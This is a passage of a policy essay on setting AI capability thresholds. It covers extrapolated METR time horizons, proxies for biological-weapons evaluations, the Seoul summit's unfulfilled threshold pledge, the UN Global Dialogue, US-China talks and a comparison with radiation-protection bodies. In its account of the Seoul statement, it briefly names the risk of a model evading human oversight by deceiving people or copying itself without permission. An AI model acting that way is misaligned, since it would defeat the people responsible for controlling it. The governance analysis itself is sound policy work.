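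METR does not trust measurements above 16 hours with its current tasks, and both limits are higher than that. A government that adopted either row could therefore be unable to confirm that a model had reached the limit. It could instead act on the earliest date in the row, but this would replace the capability threshold with a deadline. A deadline is easy to enforce, but it would restrict models even if progress had stopped.

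The table also has no column for a plateau, where models might never reach either limit, or for a further acceleration. In a pilot survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, specialists in forecasting AI gave a 20% chance that developers would soon make six years' worth of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in two years. Forecasters with strong general records gave 8%. If this acceleration meant that the horizon doubled three times as fast as its average since 2019, models would reach 320 hours in January 2027. A column for this case would make the higher limit look much more urgent, although neither group considered such an acceleration likely.

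### Whether a time horizon tracks danger

The table's largest assumption, which nobody has established, is that the probability of an attack rises in step with the length of software tasks a model can complete. The table also uses a single horizon for all systems built on the same model, although Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess each system as a whole, including its tools.

Even the horizon depends on the kind of work. In the 2025 data that Hobbs and colleagues used, the horizon for answering PhD-level science questions was over 12 hours and doubling every two and a half months. For operating a computer, it was under two minutes and doubling every four months. If those trends held, models would have reached a 32-hour limit after about three months on the first measure and more than three years on the second. A panel would have to explain which measure, if any, mattered for a given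 attack.

Karnofsky's tripwire is much closer to the harm, because it describes what a person could do with the model's help. But testing it directly would mean asking people to build and release a weapon. His primer describes some substitutes:

- Participants carry out similar laboratory work with a harmless organism.
- A human expert plays the part of a future AI model, so that researchers can see where advice helps most.
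- The model answers written questions about biology or chemistry.

The written questions are the cheapest option but the least direct measure of the danger. The biosecurity researcher Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, points out that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. He suggests starting from an experiment that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, and designing practical tests from there.

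A panel can therefore extrapolate the time horizon, which would put dates in the table but is only weakly connected with harm, or use results from laboratory trials, which are better evidence about harm but too few to show a trend. For biological weapons, the trials seem the better choice even though the date columns would be empty, because a government can act on a well-founded limit without knowing when models will reach it.

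A panel would need other tables for other dangers. Karnofsky (2024) followed his primer with a piece on candidate tripwires. But he warns in the primer that if-then commitments don't suit harms that build up through many small incidents, where noticing and reacting may work better. A threshold table would have the same weakness, and a panel that published only tables might draw attention away from such harms.

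### Who chooses the rows

The illustrative table has two rows because its invented example has two governments, and a reader could easily conclude that reasonable limits lie between 32 and 320 hours. A third government that valued a life at $100 million would want the restriction to start at 3.2 hours, a level that models probably passed before 2026, and adding its row would make 32 hours look like a compromise. If the third government instead valued a life at $100,000, its limit would be 3,200 hours, and 320 hours would look like the compromise.

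The table also omits cheaper measures, such as the filters that were worth having from 1.6 hours in the same example. Without a row for them, the government that values a life at $10 million might think it had nothing to do until models reached 32 hours. The table has no row for a ban either, so people who favour one could fairly complain that it ignores their option. One proposed treaty that Scholefield and colleagues review would confine the largest models to an international laboratory and prohibit still larger ones.

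Organisations that write AI scenarios make similar choices, and don't always base them on likelihood. The OECD uses four scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five, chosen "not only for plausibility" but also to provoke thought. The British government published five in July 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). GO-Science, the government's science office, says in *AI Scenarios 2030* that it wants departments to use the set as a "shared baseline". This should make their plans more consistent, but if the set omits an important possibility, every department may overlook it.

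Governments could choose the rows by telling the panel, publicly or in confidence, how much risk they would accept. But governments that don't want restrictions might refuse to answer or give an absurdly high tolerance. The panel could also add rows for the limits developers already use and for the strictest and most lenient positions in published research.

The panel should also publish the formula and the estimates behind the table. Anyone could then calculate a missing row in a minute, or use a new measurement without waiting for the next annual report. This would make omissions much easier to expose, although the panel would still have influence because most readers will look only at the printed rows.

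### Whether the UN panel could publish it

The UN panel's summary reports must be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, and a conditional table meets that requirement if the panel words it carefully. For example, the panel could write "safeguards that would halve the risk", which is a claim that evidence could refute, instead of "safeguards needed", which sounds like an instruction. The panel has already compared four ways of releasing a model without choosing one, so the table would apply the same method to a more sensitive subject.

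The requirement to synthesise and analyse existing research is a greater obstacle. Extrapolating METR's measurements probably counts as analysis, but inventing a probability of attack for each time horizon, as the illustrative table does, does not, so the panel would have to find published estimates. Jackson and colleagues compare two leading methods for producing them. In one, experts make estimates for each step of particular attack scenarios. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and probabilities that analysts can update as test results and incidents come in. Neither is ready for routine use, and Jackson and colleagues list many open questions about both.

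Until such estimates exist, the panel could publish an incomplete table listing several horizons, the dates when models might reach them and the safeguards available. It could add a note that nobody can yet say what level of risk each horizon represents. A government could not use this table to choose a limit, but it would know which research to fund.

The panel would also have to state beside the table that it leaves out military uses, as the mandate requires. The table would fit better in a thematic brief than in the annual report because the panel can issue a brief whenever the measurements change, although briefs receive less scrutiny.

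The International AI Safety Report would face fewer formal obstacles to including such a table, since its rule excludes only specific policy recommendations and it has already printed the OECD's scenarios. India's government, at least, might welcome one. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the country's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described capability thresholds and if-then commitments as practical approaches to reducing serious failures.

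Timing may affect how governments receive such a table more than the wording of either mandate does. In February 2026, a 32-hour limit would have concerned models that nobody had released. By October, readers could infer from the same row that particular companies were already selling models above some governments' limits. Those companies would probably see the table as an accusation, even though it would be no more prescriptive than before.

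## Who sets the line when the panel does not

A conditional table sets no limit until someone with authority chooses a row. The UN panel's co-chairs leave that choice to governments, and in July Ressa told UN News that the question was now "will its Member States move?" Governments said in 2024 that they would work on shared thresholds for dangerous AI, but more than two years later there is no sign that they have agreed on one.

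### The Seoul undertaking

On May 22, 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without mitigation, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. For example, a model might help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

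The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that nations had "signed up to developing proposals" within months. The ministers' own wording was weaker. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France, and they put no country or institution in charge of writing them.

The ministers didn't ask the existing scientific panel for help either. They noted the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report and looked forward to the final one, but in the next paragraph they named only companies, civil society and academia as partners in the work on thresholds. The panel's own rule barred it from recommending a threshold, but ministers could have asked it to assess a few candidates.

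China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Even if the agreement had succeeded completely, it would have left out one of the two countries whose companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models.

The proposals were due by the Paris summit of February 2025. About 60 countries signed that summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, in which they praised the earlier summits' work on safety and noted the resulting voluntary commitments. The statement contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain did not sign it. At the New Delhi summit a year later, the Indian hosts emphasized mainly development and wider access to AI. That summit's declaration set no threshold either, although India's technology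 minister had just spoken well of the idea.

People who follow these negotiations closely don't seem to know of an agreed threshold. At a meeting on AI diplomacy earlier that month, participants called the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods "a major gap", according to the *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026). Jackson and colleagues' history of AI thresholds starts with the Seoul documents and moves on to the companies' safety frameworks.

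Those frameworks came from a separate set of commitments, which 16 developers signed at Seoul with the same deadline. Many of the companies published frameworks with thresholds, however vague. This was partly because each company could decide alone, whereas the 27 governments had to agree with one another. Each company also knew it had to write its own document, while no government had a particular reason to go first.

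### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The political forum closest to the UN's panel is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly established in the same resolution that created the panel. It first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, with over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The panel presented its preliminary report on the first day, and Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the report as the evidence base for the discussions.

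Secretary-General Guterres wanted governments to do more than discuss the report. His message when it came out was "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. In Geneva he named red lines as one of four priorities, along with safety, capacity and transparency, IISD reported.

But delegates had no way to adopt a red line. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the Dialogue produces no binding outputs. Its co-chairs write a summary that governments do not negotiate, which reduces its political weight. The summary is therefore quicker to produce than an IPCC summary for policymakers, but a government can ignore it without going back on anything it has said.

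The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs observed. Participants broadly agreed that AI has great promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks, that poorer countries need more computing power and skills, that human rights and children need protection, and that nobody can govern AI alone. None of the four areas concerns a capability threshold or gives the panel a new task. One of the Dialogue's four themes was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", but the area of convergence closest to that theme is about making countries' approaches compatible.

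Some participants had asked for more. In CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups requested that the summary include "precautionary red-line provisions", one of which would prohibit AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. This provision doesn't specify a level of ability, so it might rule out a good AI chemistry tutor. A government that wanted to adopt it would soon need evidence that a panel can supply, such as how much different models help a novice.

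The governments' priorities probably explain the result at least as well as the Dialogue's weak powers do. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A minister whose country has hardly any computing power may see a limit on the most advanced models as a matter for other countries.

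The United States sent a White House science adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) regret that the American government took little or no part in the Dialogue. They want the Dialogue to separate issues that need more discussion from harms that researchers have already documented, and to work towards enforceable red lines for those harms. This approach would suit surveillance or discrimination, but it would do much less for capability thresholds, which are meant to prevent harms that nobody has yet had the chance to document.

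The second Dialogue will take place in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, and the panel's next annual report will inform it, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair it. South Korea also co-chaired the Seoul summit, so it would be well placed to ask what happened to the thresholds.

Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise pointed out that the panel has a three-year remit, while the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. In 2028 the panel could be writing for a forum that no longer exists. Governments might extend the Dialogue in 2027, when they review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both bodies.

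In the meantime, the panel planned thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. In the governance brief, the panel could examine whether developers' thresholds work, without recommending any. The panel can also change its plans, as it did in September when it published a brief on the Hugging Face breach.

### Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China might do more to limit capabilities than one among 163 delegations. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reports that the US government announced on September 25, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, that the two sides would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super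 Intelligence Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November.

Neither measure is a capability threshold, but officials who run an incident channel need a rule for which incidents are serious enough to report. That rule could be the first small line the two governments have to agree on.

China is also building its own forum. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. If the organisation ever discussed thresholds, governments might end up with two competing sets.

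Four days after the announcement about China, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). None of these is a shared capability threshold. Without one, an auditor can check whether a company kept to its own thresholds, but not whether they were strict enough.

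The US government may already have an unpublished threshold. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2, 2026 that creates a classified process for designating "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing, so designation has little effect. But if designation depends on what a model can do, the country with the most advanced developers has a capability threshold that other governments can't examine. The US government can also stop a model without any international threshold, as it showed that month when it ordered Anthropic to disable two models.

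### How radiation protection divides the work

In radiation protection, different bodies assess the science, recommend limits and make law. UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, estimates how much harm a given dose does. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body that radiologists founded in 1928, recommends dose limits. The commission assumes that even a small dose adds a small risk of cancer, so its members can't derive a perfectly safe limit from the evidence and have to judge how much risk is tolerable. In 2007, the ICRP kept its recommended limit for the public at 1 millisievert a year, not counting natural background radiation or medical treatment. It estimates a roughly 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, so a year at that limit adds a risk of about one in 20,000. States decide what to put into law, and they don't always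 follow the recommendation. For workers, the ICRP recommends an average of no more than 20 millisieverts a year over five years, but the United States still allows 50 in any year.

### Three designs for AI

Governments could divide the work on AI in at least three ways.

| Design | Who chooses the risk tolerance | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel informs and a political forum decides | Governments, jointly | The panel, and a Dialogue with one more session | A forum that can adopt decisions, includes the United States and China, and has a duty to consider thresholds |
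| A separate expert body recommends | The experts at first, then each state when it legislates | Testing institutes and informal meetings of scientists | A mandate, independent funding and a measure of ability that tracks harm |
| Governments ask the panel to assess lines they name | Governments, before the panel starts work | The panel, its thematic briefs and its briefings to the General Assembly | An agreed list of lines, a formal way to submit it and published estimates of harm |

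The first design resembles climate policy, except that the Global Dialogue has no treaty behind it. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue work towards a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" in planned stages. This would give delegates something to produce each year, but not the power to decide. The UN also did not adopt the Oxford proposal's council of states, which could at least have voted on the panel's text.

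Governments could agree on words first and numbers later. Scholefield and colleagues review one proposed framework convention under which an international laboratory would develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and development above an "unacceptable" level would stop until adequate controls existed. These words could be easier to agree on than a benchmark score because each government can interpret them according to how much risk it accepts. The 1992 climate convention used "dangerous" in the same way, and governments then took 23 years to put a temperature limit into a treaty.

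The United States and China could agree on a limit sooner by themselves, and if both enforced it, it would cover most leading developers. Other countries would then have to accept the two governments' risk tolerance, though they might still prefer that to having no limit.

The second design follows the ICRP in having a separate body set the threshold. The main advantage is that this body would take the blame for a bad threshold, so governments could reject it and still trust the panel's findings. For this to work, the two bodies would need different members. This may be difficult because few scientists are well known enough to convince governments, and the same ones keep appearing. Bengio, for example, chairs one panel, co-chairs the other and signed the red lines that scientists drew up in Beijing.

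Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* outlines part of what such a body might do. Developers would have to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines like those from Beijing. Early-warning thresholds would mark the level of ability at which a model might be getting close to a red line. The proposal acknowledges that scientists first need to agree more on the risks and the red lines. National authorities would also struggle to check the developers' evidence. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe.

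An AI body modelled on the ICRP would also lack anything like the sievert, which lets inspectors in different countries compare a worker's dose with the same limit. But the ICRP didn't wait for mature science. It began 27 years before the UN created UNSCEAR, and it has revised its limits several times since. An AI body could start with modest recommendations, such as the capability level at which outsiders should test a model, and add stricter ones as measurements improved. Individual states could adopt them without waiting for a treaty.

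The third design has precedents in the Structured Expert Dialogue and the commissioned report on 1.5 °C. Governments might ask the panel what would follow if they required safeguards once a model could help novices complete four of ten laboratory steps, and what would change if they waited until novices could complete six. The panel could answer without prescribing anything, because governments would have chosen both thresholds.

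Governments can already ask the panel such questions. Under resolution 79/325, the panel updates the General Assembly in an interactive dialogue up to twice a year, according to the United Nations. But a question asked there doesn't oblige the panel to spend months on the answer, and the panel itself decides when a thematic brief is needed. The Assembly could pass a resolution requesting one. That would revive the argument about government influence over the panel, whose members have promised not to take instructions. A request to assess a threshold is compatible with that promise as long as governments have no say in the answer, though some members may worry that it would lead to further requests.

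A harder problem is that governments would choose which thresholds the panel assessed, and governments with large AI industries might name only lenient ones. Letting any group of, say, 20 states add a threshold would help. The 22 countries that signed September's declaration on human control of AI could then add one.

For many lines, the panel would have to answer that nobody has run the trial. Governments would at least know which lines were untested, and could pay for the trial if they wanted a better answer.

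This design needs the fewest new institutions of the three but leaves the most undone. Governments would have an assessment of each line but no forum for choosing one together, so they would have to act separately or build the forum that the first design needs. If the panel could answer a request in two months, about as long as it took with the Hugging Face breach, governments would have to agree on their questions by the end of February to get an answer before the New York meeting.
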